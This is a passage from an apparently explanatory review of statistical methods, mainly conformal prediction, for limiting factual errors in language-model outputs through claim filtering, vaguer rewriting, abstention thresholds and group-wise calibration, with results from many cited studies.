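With a cut-off of 0.6, the original filter keeps steps 1 and 3, so the total appears but the cost of the children's tickets does not. The ancestor rule also removes step 3, which leaves only step 1. The remaining answer is coherent, but the filtering is wasteful because it deletes two true steps to remove one false one.

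The adjusted score reduces this waste by averaging a claim's own score with the median score of the claims that rely on it, directly or indirectly. The high score of step 3 now raises that of step 2, so the filter keeps the first three steps and removes only the mistake. (In practice, calibration would give each kind of score its own cut-off.)

Most readers could work out the missing £15 for themselves. The acceptable size of a gap depends on the reader, and in this method the people who label the calibration answers decide it.

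The lower bound, that at least 1 − α of answers are coherently factual, requires only exchangeability. It holds even if the graph is bad, provided the judge checks the trimmed texts themselves. Checking all of them is slow, so the researchers also tried labelling single claims and using the graph to determine which combinations were coherent. When they calibrated on these quicker labels and tested against labels from the full checks, the results on MATH stayed within the theoretical bounds.

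On GPT-4's MATH solutions from the original experiments, the new filter made 90% of answers coherently factual while keeping close to 80% of the claims. With a target of 85% of answers, it kept nearly 90% of the claims. The original filter missed its targets when judged by this stricter standard. However, the new filter's answers were no more complete. At the 90% target, 64% of its error-free outputs contained a correct final answer, the same share as with the original filter.

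An unfinished solution can still be a useful starting point. The researchers gave the filtered solutions back to the model and asked it to fill in the gaps. At the 95% target, the error rate fell from 28% to 10% with the coherent solutions, but only to 26% with those from the original filter. At the 85% target, the rates were 14% and 19%, respectively. The guarantee covers the filtered text but not what the model adds to it.

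GPT-4o had trouble drawing graphs for long solutions. For biographies, its graphs were nonsensical and contained loops, because most facts about a person do not follow from one another.

### Training the scorer and correcting steps

Frequency scoring, which the coherent filter also uses, penalises unusual methods even when they are correct. Hittesdorf and colleagues describe a solution that used Vieta's formulas, which relate the roots of an equation to its coefficients. All 12 claims in it were true, but the model rarely used this method when asked again. At α = 0.06, the frequency-based filter deleted all 12 claims, while a scorer the researchers had trained kept nine.

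Their scorer adds up weighted features of each claim, such as its frequency, its position in the solution and its connections in the graph. To find good weights, training calibrates a filter on some solutions, applies it to others and counts how many true claims it keeps. A filter normally either keeps a claim or removes it, so a small change in the weights often doesn't change the count. Training therefore uses a smooth version of the filter, in which a claim can be, say, 70% kept. After training, the method switches back to the ordinary filter, which restores the guarantee.

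In tests on GPT-5 mini's solutions to 202 MATH problems, the trained scorer kept 60% to 105% more claims than frequency scoring at targets between 92% and 95%. At 97%, it kept 141% more, and the share of correct answers came within half a percentage point of the target. But that increase was from 0.73 claims per solution to 1.76, out of an average of 7.3. The filter still removed about three quarters of the claims, although 81% of the original solutions contained no mistakes. At targets of 98% and above, it removed every claim.

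Results were mixed on FELM, a collection of reasoning, mathematics, science and general knowledge problems. The trained scorer met nine of ten targets and kept more claims than frequency scoring at six of those nine. Hittesdorf and colleagues warn that the scorer may work less well on arguments that are well structured but wrong, because it gives higher scores to well-connected claims.

A system can also replace a bad step instead of deleting it. Mo, Tan and Zhang (2026), in *Though Language Models Err While They Strive*, check each step of a scientific solution as the model writes it. The checks include fixed rules, such as conservation of energy and consistent units, and a neural network's assessment of the logic. If a step fails, the model writes a new one, starting from the steps that passed. A coherent filter then provides the statistical guarantee. At a 90% target, the system kept 80%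 of claims and took 53 seconds per problem, while a filter that judged claims separately kept 65%.

On PhyX, a set of physics problems with pictures, 91.7% of the system's output was scientifically valid, but only 50.1% of its final answers were right. A solution can be consistent with every physical law and still be wrong because the system misread the diagram or answered a different question. The accuracy gain over GPT-4 was modest, and its size is uncertain because the paper gives GPT-4's score as 43.5% in one place and 45.8% in another. The paper also reports that the full system needs 2.3 times the computation of the unassisted model, while a version with fewer components needs 3.1 times. These results are weaker evidence than the two earlier studies of coherent filtering.

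### Making claims vaguer

Deleting the claim "born on 30 July 1942" because the exact date is doubtful also removes the decade, which the model may be able to give reliably. Replacing the claim with "born in the 1940s" keeps the decade. The conformal factuality theorem allows this kind of rewriting, but Mohri and Hashimoto's algorithm only deletes whole claims.

Conformal linguistic calibration, by Jiang and colleagues, chooses how vague to make the answer to a short question. Suppose a system prompts a model 100 times for a person's date of birth. It gets "30 July 1942" 45 times, other dates in 1942 20 times, other dates in the 1940s 20 times, and dates in other decades 15 times. "Born in 1942" then covers 65 of the answers, and "born in the 1940s" covers 85. If calibration has set the threshold at 80 answers, the system returns "born in the 1940s".

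The system starts with the most common answer and adds the ones closest to it in meaning, even if others are more frequent. Choosing similar answers makes it easier for a language model, GPT-4o in the experiments, to describe the group in one phrase. The prompt presents the answers as the beliefs of someone who makes mistakes, because otherwise GPT-4o tends to leave out the ones it classifies as false.

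A vaguer claim can occasionally introduce a new mistake, so Jiang and colleagues set the required number with Learn Then Test, which gives the same two-part guarantee as it does for sets of sampled answers. An answer counts as correct if it is relevant and consistent with the reference, however vague it is.

Tests of the method used Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions and on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen because GPT-4 got them wrong. The share of correct answers stayed close to the guaranteed minimum, so the answers were not much vaguer than the guarantee required. When asked where the singer Pepi Litman was born, the model first said Kyiv, which was wrong. The next answer, a major cultural centre in central or eastern Ukraine, was less specific but also wrong. The model then gave a correct answer by saying only that it was a major cultural centre of Ukraine.

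On SimpleQA, making answers vaguer raised accuracy far more than withholding the least certain ones, and every question still received an answer. With enough vagueness, the small model scored higher than GPT-4o, which gets 38% right, but the comparison is hardly fair because GPT-4o had to give specific answers.

Jiang and colleagues measured the information lost by estimating how hard each claim would be to predict from what the reader already knew. Claims became steadily easier to predict as they raised the required confidence. When they told the model to rewrite its answer until it was confident enough, it often produced a claim with little information.

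Sampling 100 answers and calling GPT-4o several times is expensive, so Llama 3 8B was also trained to rewrite a claim directly. The user specifies a confidence level, from "guess" to "certain", and the model adjusts how vague the claim is. On claims from biographies, higher confidence levels gave higher FActScores. But the guarantee does not apply to biographies, because the training examples and their thresholds came from short questions.

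*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) introduces a method for long answers. For each doubtful claim, the model writes a series of vaguer versions, assigns a confidence to each, and keeps the most specific version whose confidence is above a threshold. It deletes the claim only if no version meets the threshold. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) similarly adjusts the precision of each claim for AI agents.

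Goren and colleagues measure a claim's information by how few people, or other things of the same type, it could describe:

information = 1 − log(number that fit the claim) / log(total number).

Of about 12.4 million people in the database Wikidata, 20,313 were born in London, so "born in London" gets an information score of 0.39. "Born in England" fits 135,340 people and scores 0.28. Replacing London with England therefore keeps about 70% of the information that would be lost by deleting the claim.

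A comparison across five models tested rewriting doubtful claims against deleting them, measuring the share of false claims at each level of retained information. Over the whole range, rewriting reduced this share by an average of 21% on biographies and 13% on questions from 38 subject areas. For GPT-5.2's biographies, the reduction was 36%. Human and model judges generally preferred the rewritten answers to the originals, though the strength of the preference depended on the model. The method leaves false claims unchanged when the model assigns them high confidence.

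The accompanying guarantee is weaker than conformal factuality's, under which a whole answer is probably true. Like the method of Prinster and colleagues, it limits only the average share of false claims. Here, the limit is a chosen target plus a small allowance, and it holds with a set probability. Rewriting can also make a claim too vague to be useful, just as removing claims can leave an empty answer. "Alan Turing was a person" is true, but it scores zero for information because it describes everyone in the database.

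## When should a model decline to answer, and what can be promised about the rest?

A system can leave the model's text unchanged, rather than deleting claims or making them vaguer, and decide only whether to show it, as the classifier did when it passed difficult eye scans to a specialist. The guarantee can be that there will be few wrong answers among all the questions the system receives, or few among the ones it answers, and people often confuse the two.

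Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions, answers 100 of them and gets 50 of those answers wrong. Its overall error rate, meaning the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer, is only 5%. But half of the answers it gives are wrong. A simple formula connects the two figures:

overall error rate = answer rate × error rate among the answers.

A system can meet a limit on its error rate across all enquiries just by answering rarely. Such a limit may suit an organisation that wants to cap the number of mistakes per thousand enquiries, but someone reading a single answer needs a limit on the error rate among the enquiries the system does answer.

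Neither accuracy on answered questions nor the overall error rate shows by itself how well a system chooses what to decline. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of them right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first answers 0.05% of all questions wrongly, and the second 8%. The second model does worse on both measures, but it might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

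### Conformal abstention

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) limits the overall error rate, using agreement between samples as the score. The model gives its main answer, answers the same question ten more times, and is then prompted to count how many of the ten match the main answer. Different answers can match if they are equally good responses to the question, such as "London" and "Paris" when someone asks for a European capital. The system shows the main answer if enough samples match it, and otherwise says that it doesn't know.

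To set the threshold, the method runs the system on n calibration questions with known answers. For each possible threshold it counts k, the number of wrong answers the system would show. It then picks the lowest threshold for which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 99 calibration questions and α = 0.1, the system may show at most nine wrong answers. The extra 1 in the numerator allows for a wrong answer to the new question. Because raising the threshold never adds wrong answers, this limit keeps the overall error rate at or below α, on average over questions and calibration sets, given exchangeability.

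One test used Google's Gemini Pro and 4,000 puzzles about when a person could have visited a place. With 3,200 puzzles for calibration and a 10% target, the average results were:

| Score | Questions declined | Overall error rate | Error rate among the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of matching samples | 11.2% | 6.5% | 7.3% |
| Expected number of matches, from the model's probabilities | 11.7% | 8.2% | 9.3% |
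| Probability the model gave its main answer | 21.9% | 8.4% | 10.8% |

The last column follows from the other two by the formula above. All three scores met the 10% limit on overall errors, but with the probability score, more than 10% of the answers given were wrong. The two error rates are close here because the system answered most of the questions.

With the probability score, the model also declined about twice as many questions as with either of the other two scores. Many of its replies to these puzzles were whole paragraphs, and the probability of a text depends heavily on its length. On trivia questions with short answers, the three scores did about equally well.

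The error rates above come from an automatic judge. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked 100 of the puzzle answers by hand and found that one standard measure of word overlap misjudged 45 of them and another misjudged 13. They therefore asked the model to rate how similar each answer was to the reference, which produced four mistakes. They calculated that the true error rate is on average at most five percentage points above the measured one, so the true rate behind the 8.2% in the table could be as high as about 13%.

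### Selective generation

*Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) limits the error rate among the answers a model gives when it does not decline. This is harder because a stricter threshold for answering does not always lower that rate. The method therefore needs an upper limit on the true error rate at each threshold it considers, as does Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure for images.

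Lee and colleagues count an answer as correct if it entails the reference answer, whereas Mohri and Hashimoto required the reference to entail the answer. "A coastal city" was therefore a correct reply to the question about the largest US city under Mohri and Hashimoto's test, but it fails Lee and colleagues' test because it does not imply New York. Their test rules out evasive answers, but an answer that names New York and adds a false detail can still pass because it implies the reference.

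The labels were looser than the definition. One answer labelled correct says that "The Curious Journey of Benjamin Button" came out in 2008. The reference gives the full date, 25 December 2008, which the year alone does not imply, and the film is called *The Curious Case of Benjamin Button*.

Human labels are expensive, so an entailment model labels most of the calibration answers, and a smaller set with human labels shows how often that model is wrong. Suppose the model accepts 850 of 1,000 answers, including 30 that are wrong, and rejects the other 150, including 40 that are right. The number of wrong answers is then 150 − 40 + 30 = 140. These numbers are not known exactly, so the method uses upper limits for the 150 and the 30 and a lower limit for the 40.

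Lee and colleagues tested the method on questions from Natural Questions. They aimed for an error rate of at most 25% among the answers, allowing a 2% chance that the calibration data would lead to a higher rate. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 73% of the questions and got 15.9% of those answers wrong. Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, answered 32% and got 6.9% wrong. Both error rates are well below the target, so the method probably declined more questions than it needed to. When they judged correctness by exact wording, many correct answers counted as errors, so GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 53% to 55% of the questions.

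*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) describes a simpler version for calibration sets in which every answer is labelled. This version also selects the most permissive threshold whose upper limit meets the target, and if no threshold does, it reports that the target is unattainable.

This requires a fairly large calibration set. With a 5% target and a 5% chance of failure, a single threshold qualifies only if at least 59 calibration answers pass it, even if all of them are right. With a list of 100 thresholds fixed in advance, the theorem divides the permitted chance of failure by 100, which raises the minimum to 149. The algorithm as printed in the paper tries every score in the calibration set as a threshold and skips this division, so the theorem does not cover it.

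### Choosing the answer rate first

A method from April 2026 starts from the answer rate instead of the error rate. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, let the user decide what share of questions the model should answer. The usual argument about ranks then guarantees that share to within 1/(n+1). (Their α is the share of questions the model declines.)

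For the correctness of the answers, they use Bayes' rule:

P(correct, if answered) = P(answered, if correct) × P(correct) / P(answered).

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 calibration questions right. The threshold lets through 50 answers, including 45 of the 60 right ones. The formula gives 0.75 × 0.6 / 0.5, or 90%, which is the share of right answers among the 50. After small corrections for sample size, the guaranteed minimum is about 88%.

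That minimum doesn't fully account for chance. The proof treats the share of right answers in the calibration set as the model's true accuracy, and the share of right answers that pass is fixed only after looking at the data. With 45 right answers out of 50, an exact lower limit on the true accuracy, with 95% confidence, would be about 80%. The result is a good approximation for large calibration sets but weaker than the finite-sample guarantee the paper describes. In an experiment with Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, the observed accuracy stayed above the computed minimum at a wide range of thresholds.

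The paper also introduces a confidence score based on activity inside the model. Some layers of a language model store much of its factual knowledge. The score measures how strongly those layers change the model's internal representation of the text, how much they change its direction, and how closely the representation resembles those behind earlier correct answers.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the new score was higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one 86% of the time, compared with 70% for the best of eight existing scores. On questions that require common sense, it was only one percentage point better, at 72%. Across six datasets, an average of 75% of the answers given were correct. However, the score needs many labelled examples, and building it took 80% of each dataset before calibration began.

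### Information-lift certificates

In *Selective Risk Certification for LLM Outputs via Information-Lift Statistics*, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025) compare the model with a cruder one, such as a table of word frequencies. A word's lift is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model to its probability under the cruder one. If the model gives the gene name "BRCA1" a probability of 0.10 and the cruder one gives it 0.01, the lift is ln 10, or about 2.3. The lift of "the" is close to zero because both models give it about the same probability. The system sets negative lifts to zero, caps large ones at 12, and shows the answer if the average is high enough.

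In tests on eight datasets, the method answered 77% of questions at a 2% error rate, ten percentage points more than the best alternative. It also blocked 96% of the errors in a set of 100 dangerous medical examples, compared with 18% to 31% for the other methods. In one case, GPT-4's output listed cimetidine, an ulcer drug, as a standard treatment for lung cancer. The method withheld this claim because its average lift was 2.1, below the threshold of 4.5.

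These are good results for a confidence score, but the theory behind the guarantee is much less convincing. The main theorem limits the average lift, not the error rate. The algorithm lists the target error rate as an input, but its formula for the threshold uses only the calibration lifts, so it would return the same threshold whether 2% or 50% of the calibration answers were wrong. Another proposition states that the error rate will meet the target, but this requires some link between lift and truth, and a model that confidently names the wrong gene can produce a high lift.

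The paper suggests that dangerous errors have low lift because the cruder model finds them improbable, but by its own definition that would raise the lift. Akter and colleagues warn that the medical results are not safety guarantees, and that the method treats trivial and catastrophic errors alike.

### The abstention floor

However good the score is, a model that makes many mistakes has to decline many questions. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculated the minimum. Give every output a loss between 0 (perfect) and 1 (completely wrong), and let μ be the average loss if the system answers everything. Suppose it answers a share p of the questions, with an average loss of at most α among those answers. The outputs it withholds have a loss of at most 1 each, so

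μ ≤ αp + (1 − p).

Rearranging this gives the share the system must decline:

1 − p ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

In one of Kotte's cases, a model with 72 billion parameters extracts names from news articles with an average loss of 0.24. To reduce the average loss on the inputs it answers to 0.10, the model must decline at least 0.14 / 0.90, or 15.6%, of all inputs.

The figure exceeds 14% because withholding wrong answers also reduces the number of answers given. Suppose each answer is either right or wrong, and 240 of 1,000 are wrong. If the system withholds 140 of the wrong ones, 100 of the remaining 860 are wrong, or 11.6%. It has to withhold 156 to get below 10%. Withholding 140 is enough if the 10% limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all 1,000, including those withheld.

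The floor assumes that the system withholds only the worst outputs, so a real system usually has to decline more. Sometimes it has to decline everything. For example, if every output has a loss of exactly 0.24, no threshold brings the average loss down to 0.10.

For long answers, the minimum share that a model must decline is very high. If 75% of its biographies contain some error, a 10% error target means declining at least 0.65 / 0.90, or 72%. GPT-4's biographies in Mohri and Hashimoto's experiments had about this error rate. Even at their 20% target, a system that could only show or withhold whole biographies would have had to decline about two thirds of them, whereas Mohri and Hashimoto's filter left some text in most.

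Trimming claims from an answer can avoid the floor because the calculation assumes that the system shows outputs unchanged. If an answer makes only one claim, deleting it is the same as declining to answer. Whole-answer abstention therefore suits short answers, which the model often gets completely right, and trimming suits long ones.

### Certifying structured outputs

Kotte tested how often a guarantee was achievable in practice, using six open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The eight datasets covered extracting names, filling in data fields, answering short factual questions and choosing between fixed options, but not writing essays or other long prose. Combining the models, datasets and confidence scores gave 179 set-ups, each tested at four error targets of 20% or less, giving 716 configurations. A configuration counted as certified if calibration found a threshold whose error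 limit met the target, with a 10% chance of being wrong.

The floor alone rules out answering most questions on several of these tasks. For the five smaller models, the averages at a 10% target were:

| Dataset | Average loss if the model answers everything | Minimum share to decline |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in data fields | 3.3% | 0% |
| Exam questions in the humanities | 33.3% | 25.9% |
| Names in news articles (CoNLL-2003) | 35.6% | 28.4% |
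| TriviaQA | 44.1% | 37.9% |
| Natural Questions | 80.4% | 78.2% |

Kotte compared three ways of computing the error limit. The simplest uses only the average loss and the number of examples, and it certified 51 configurations. A second also accounts for how much the losses vary, which raised the total to 72.

The most successful one certified 80, or 11% of the total, by treating calibration as a series of bets that the average loss is below the target. Each loss below the target increases an imaginary stake, and each loss above it reduces the stake. If the true average were at or above the target, the stake would have at most a 10% chance of ever growing tenfold, so tenfold growth is good evidence that the average is below the target. At a 10% target, with the largest bet Kotte allows, tenfold growth takes 48 flawless outputs in a row.

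The betting method mainly certified configurations in which losses varied little, where certification was least needed. It certified 72 of those 88 configurations, but only 8 of the other 628. Relaxing the target to 40% raised the certified share to 28% for extracting names and 13% for factual questions. The guarantees it did issue were reliable. Over five random splits of the data, only one of the 409 configurations it certified exceeded its target on the test questions.

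The guarantee failed when the questions came from a different dataset. Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, for example from TriviaQA to Natural Questions. In 14 of 16 such transfers, the loss among the answers exceeded the 10% target, and the system met it in the other two only by declining nearly everything. The transfers were hard, with an average loss of between 40% and 84% on the new datasets. The floor implies that any valid system would have had to decline at least a third of the questions in the easiest transfer and at least 82% in the hardest.

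A threshold that adapts after each result did no better, exceeding the target on 14 of 16 transfers at all seven speeds of adjustment. One reason is that the adaptive rule aims at the overall loss, in which a declined question counts as zero. (As printed, the rule also moves the threshold towards answering more after a bad result. The high abstention in the experiments suggests that the code did the opposite.)

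Another method, which answers only while its accumulated evidence supports the target, had no violations on the same transfers. On easier tasks it still answered 65% to 97% of the questions. But it needs to be given the correct result for every question, including those it declined. Kotte proved that a system that gets feedback only on the questions it answers cannot guarantee the target if the questions can change arbitrarily.

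### Training models to abstain

Calibrated thresholds operate outside the model, but developers can also train the model itself to say "I don't know". Ordinary training discourages this because most tests give no credit for declining. One method, TruthRL, gives a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Such training can make a model more reliable, but it does not guarantee a limit on the error rate.

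In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared trained abstention with a threshold on confidence. They set each threshold so that both systems answered the same share of questions, then asked where any difference in errors came from. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong before training. Training corrects 8 of those answers, makes 3 right answers wrong, and leads the model to decline 25 questions it used to get wrong. Wrong answers fall to 40 − (8 − 3) − 25 = 10. Of the 30 fewer errors, 5 come from better answering and 25 from better selection of which questions to answer.

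TruthRL chose which questions to decline about as well as a threshold on semantic entropy, a score of how widely sampled answers vary once grouped by meaning. The original model would have been wrong on 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined and 84.6% of those the threshold declined. TruthRL's advantage came from answering more questions correctly.

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models only for accuracy and left the decision to abstain to an external threshold. The best version used a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. The tests covered three models with seven or eight billion parameters and three sets of factual questions:

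| Trained method | Average error rate among its answers | Accuracy training plus threshold, at the same answer rate |
|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL (three versions) | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 22.6% |

The external threshold has a modest advantage over TruthRL, which came entirely from one model that reasons before answering. On the other two models, the threshold did slightly worse on average.

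An external threshold is also easier to adjust, because it can produce any answer rate without retraining. Changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining from −0.5 to +0.5 required a new training run each time, and in eight of nine cases it moved the answer rate by less than five percentage points. Zhang and colleagues did not attach a guarantee to their threshold, but a calibration method such as Dong and Shinnou's could provide one.

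### Telling models when to abstain

The simplest approach is to state the rule in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues proposed telling a model that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0, and an abstention earns t points. The model should then answer only if its chance of being right is above t. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested whether models follow this rule, using 12 versions of four open models with three to eight billion parameters.

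With no scoring rule, the models declined an average of 4% of questions, although they got only 35% to 61% right when forced to answer. The rule with t = 0.75 raised the average to 20%, but the final version of Tulu 3 still declined only 4% of questions, while the final version of OLMo 3 declined 70%.

Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average from 20% to 91%. The value of t made almost no difference, however, so this increase does not show that the models followed the rule. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points with the extra line and by 5.5 without it, whereas a model that followed the rule could only abstain more. One model made inconsistent decisions on 40% of the questions, such as declining at a low t and answering at a higher one. Even when the prompt stated the probability that the model's answer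 was correct, the models barely compared it with t.

Larger models may do better. Kalai and colleagues found that four leading models abstained more as t rose, but at t = 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored lower than a model that always abstains.

Moon also trained OLMo 3 to follow the rule at t = 0.5 and t = 0.9. The trained model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at the more permissive 0.3. How often it answered also depended on the prompt's wording. At t = 0.75 it answered 1% of questions, but when the prompt began with "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered at least 93%.

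An external threshold on the models' estimates of their own correctness gave more sensible results. With those estimates recalibrated on labelled answers to the same questions, the models answered 46% of the questions at t = 0.5, with 71% accuracy, and 17% at t = 0.75, with 82% accuracy. The results still depended on the calibration data. When Moon calibrated the estimates on TriviaQA and applied the threshold to PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects, the models answered 29% of the questions at t = 0.75 and scored worse than if they had declined them all.

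## Does a guarantee about the average answer say anything about this one?

Suppose a company filters its chatbot's answers so that exactly 90% of them are free of errors. Four fifths of the questions are about famous people and one fifth are about obscure ones. If 98% of the answers about famous people are free of errors, only 58% of the answers about obscure people are, because 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 58% = 90%. Someone who asks about a little-known painter gets the same 90% guarantee as everyone else but faces a 42% chance of an error.

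An average error rate limits the error rate in large groups of questions. If 10% of all answers contain an error, the error rate in a group that makes up a share δ of the questions is at most 0.1/δ, because at worst all the errors fall in that group. For a group that makes up a fifth of the questions, the limit is 50%. If the group makes up a tenth or less, every answer in it could contain an error, so the average guarantees nothing about a single question, which is a far smaller share.

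### Why no method can promise 90% for every input

Vovk (2012) proved in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* that, without assumptions about the data, no useful method can guarantee 90% coverage for each input separately, except for inputs that recur.

To see why, suppose a second world differs from ours only in that all scans almost identical to one particular eye scan have the grade "very severe". If "almost identical" is narrow enough, the calibration set contains no such scans and looks the same in both worlds. A method that relies only on the data must return the same set of grades for this scan in both. To be right 90% of the time in the second world, it has to include "very severe" 90% of the time. The same argument applies to the other four grades, so the set must contain at least 4.5 of the five grades on average, which is hardly better than listing them all.

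The exception is an input that appears many times, because the method can then calibrate on those appearances alone. At α = 0.1, it needs at least nine appearances. For a chatbot, such an input could be a question that many customers ask in the same words. But once someone has checked nine answers to it, the company could store a correct one.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) examines a weaker requirement, that coverage should hold in every group above a certain size. Suppose a doctor wants 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of all patients. A crude solution is to raise overall coverage to 99.5%. Even if all the errors fell in one such group, its error rate would be at most 5%. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better. The resulting predictions are usually far too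 wide to be useful. The requirement is hard to meet because "every group" includes arbitrary collections of patients who have nothing in common.

A partial solution is to give guarantees for groups chosen in advance, such as patients similar to the one in question. Barber and colleagues showed that the difficulty of doing this depends on the complexity of the collection of groups, measured by its VC dimension. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists several other partial solutions, including separate guarantees for each label.

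### Guarantees for chosen groups

Running the conformal procedure separately for each group works if every question belongs to exactly one group, but people belong to several. Liu and Wu had two small models write biographies of 8,541 people linked to Google queries. They grouped the people by nationality, sex or gender, involvement in sport or film, and how much information Wikidata has on them. Using these attributes singly and in pairs gave 77 overlapping groups.

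One of their methods starts with the same cut-off for everyone. It finds the group whose share of correct biographies is furthest from the target, giving more weight to larger groups, and sets a new cut-off for that group's members. It repeats this until the largest error stops shrinking. All the methods they tested met the overall target but had some error within groups. The methods that took groups into account had less of this error and kept about as many claims as those that did not.

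Accounting for the groups also made the probabilities for individual claims more reliable. For Llama 2 7B, the typical gap between the stated probability and the actual share of true claims fell from about nine percentage points to two. In the worst group, it fell from 28 points to 12. The same small model helped label the claims, so some of the labels are probably wrong.

In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) make the cut-off a function of the prompt. Each feature of the prompt, such as its topic, raises or lowers the cut-off by an amount fitted on the calibration answers. At α = 0.1, the fitting penalises a cut-off below an answer's safe threshold nine times as heavily as one above it by the same margin.

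With a single cut-off, the penalties balance when 10% of the safe thresholds are above it and 90% are below, which is the ordinary conformal rule. If the cut-off can move separately for each group, the penalties have to balance within every group. The fit also includes the new prompt, trying possible values for its unknown safe threshold. On average over calibration sets, 90% of the filtered answers in each chosen group are correct, even if the groups overlap.

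Cherian and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo's biographies of 8,516 people, grouped by views of each person's Wikipedia page. They allowed up to three false claims per biography because a stricter standard would have removed too much text. With a single cut-off, the error rate varied with the person's popularity. The new method brought the error rate close to the target in every group by keeping more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones.

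### Lowering the promise to keep more text

Meeting a fair 90% guarantee can still mean removing almost all of an answer. When Cherian and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo how often people need a shingles vaccine, the original filter removed nearly the whole answer at the 90% level. Their own method kept almost all of it, but guaranteed only a 63% chance that it contained no false claims.

The method picks this level separately for each question. It uses one part of the labelled data to estimate which level would keep about 70% of an answer's claims, then uses the rest to calibrate the cut-off so that the promised levels are accurate.

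The reader sees the text and the figure of 63%. A weather forecaster who gives a 63% chance of rain is well calibrated if it rains on 63% of the days with that forecast. In the same way, the method can guarantee that among medical answers with a stated probability between 60% and 65%, the share without false claims matches the average stated probability. Over a third of these answers contain an error, and the shingles answer may be one of them. The 63% figure is at least less misleading than a 90% average when reliability varies widely between questions.

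On over 4,000 medical questions, the stated probabilities ranged from about 50% to 85% and closely matched the measured shares. The filter kept at least 70% of the claims in most answers. With a fixed 90% target, it kept only 24% of claims using frequency scores, or 39% using a trained combination of four scores. GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled the claims by comparing them with reference answers, many of which a language model had written. "Correct" therefore means consistent with those references, which is a weak standard for medical advice.

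### Better scores and thresholds in 2026

Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, argue that a guarantee that is weaker for some questions than for others is unsuitable for medicine and law. Their method, MACI, keeps the guaranteed level fixed and is designed to retain more text by using better scores. It combines three large models' estimates of the probability that a claim is true.

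MACI then sorts the claims from most to least likely to be true and multiplies their estimated probabilities in that order. If three claims have estimates of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, the running products are 0.95, 0.86 and 0.68, so a threshold of 0.8 keeps the first two. If the estimates were exact and the errors independent, the running product would be the probability that all the claims kept are true. Neither condition holds in practice, so it calibrates the threshold on labelled answers, separately for each group.

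Noh and colleagues tested the method on the same collection of medical questions, with groups based on the risk of false claims. The results at an 80% target were:

| Method | Claims kept | Correct answers, low-risk group | Correct answers, high-risk group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all questions | 6% | 84% | 73% |
| Cherian and colleagues' method, fixed level | 56% | 83% | 78% |
| MACI | 71% | 79% | 80% |

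The 6% looks low compared with the 24% that Cherian and colleagues kept using frequency scores at a stricter target, so the table may exaggerate MACI's advantage over simple filters. Part of that advantage also comes from using three scoring models, since MACI kept fewer claims with only one.

On biographies, MACI kept 25% of claims at a 90% target, while Cherian and colleagues' method with a fixed level kept 11%. When Noh and colleagues allowed that level to drop until the method kept about as much text as MACI, 72% of its biographies were fully correct, compared with 90% of MACI's.

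Both methods need someone to define the groups or features. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) instead uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A small neural network predicts from the prompt's embedding how strict the filter needs to be. Dividing the claim scores by this prediction puts easy and hard prompts on a common scale, and the usual conformal procedure then sets one threshold for all of them.

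In a test with Gemma 3 12B and an 80% target, 65% of answers about artworks and 88% of those about films were fully correct with a single threshold. With the adaptive method, the figures were 81% and 80%. Across eight categories, the adaptive method reduced the average distance from the target from 6.5 percentage points to 0.9, almost as low as the 0.5 achieved by calibrating each category separately.

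The formal guarantee still covers only the overall average, because the network may predict badly for some prompts. Like the single threshold, the method removed about four fifths of the true claims, leaving fewer than five claims per answer on average.

### When the questions change over time

All these guarantees assume that new questions resemble the calibration questions, and earlier sections described systems that missed their targets when they did not. Noh and colleagues tested MACI on medical questions harder than those they had calibrated it on. At an 80% target, only 65% to 77% of answers were correct, depending on the group. Resampling the calibration set to match the new questions more closely raised this to between 75% and 84%.

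Calibration can also go out of date when the questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) varied the temperature and quantization of eight small models after calibration. Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are, and quantization stores its numbers less precisely to save memory. These changes altered the scores, and tests that kept the original settings substantially overstated how reliable the models would be in use.

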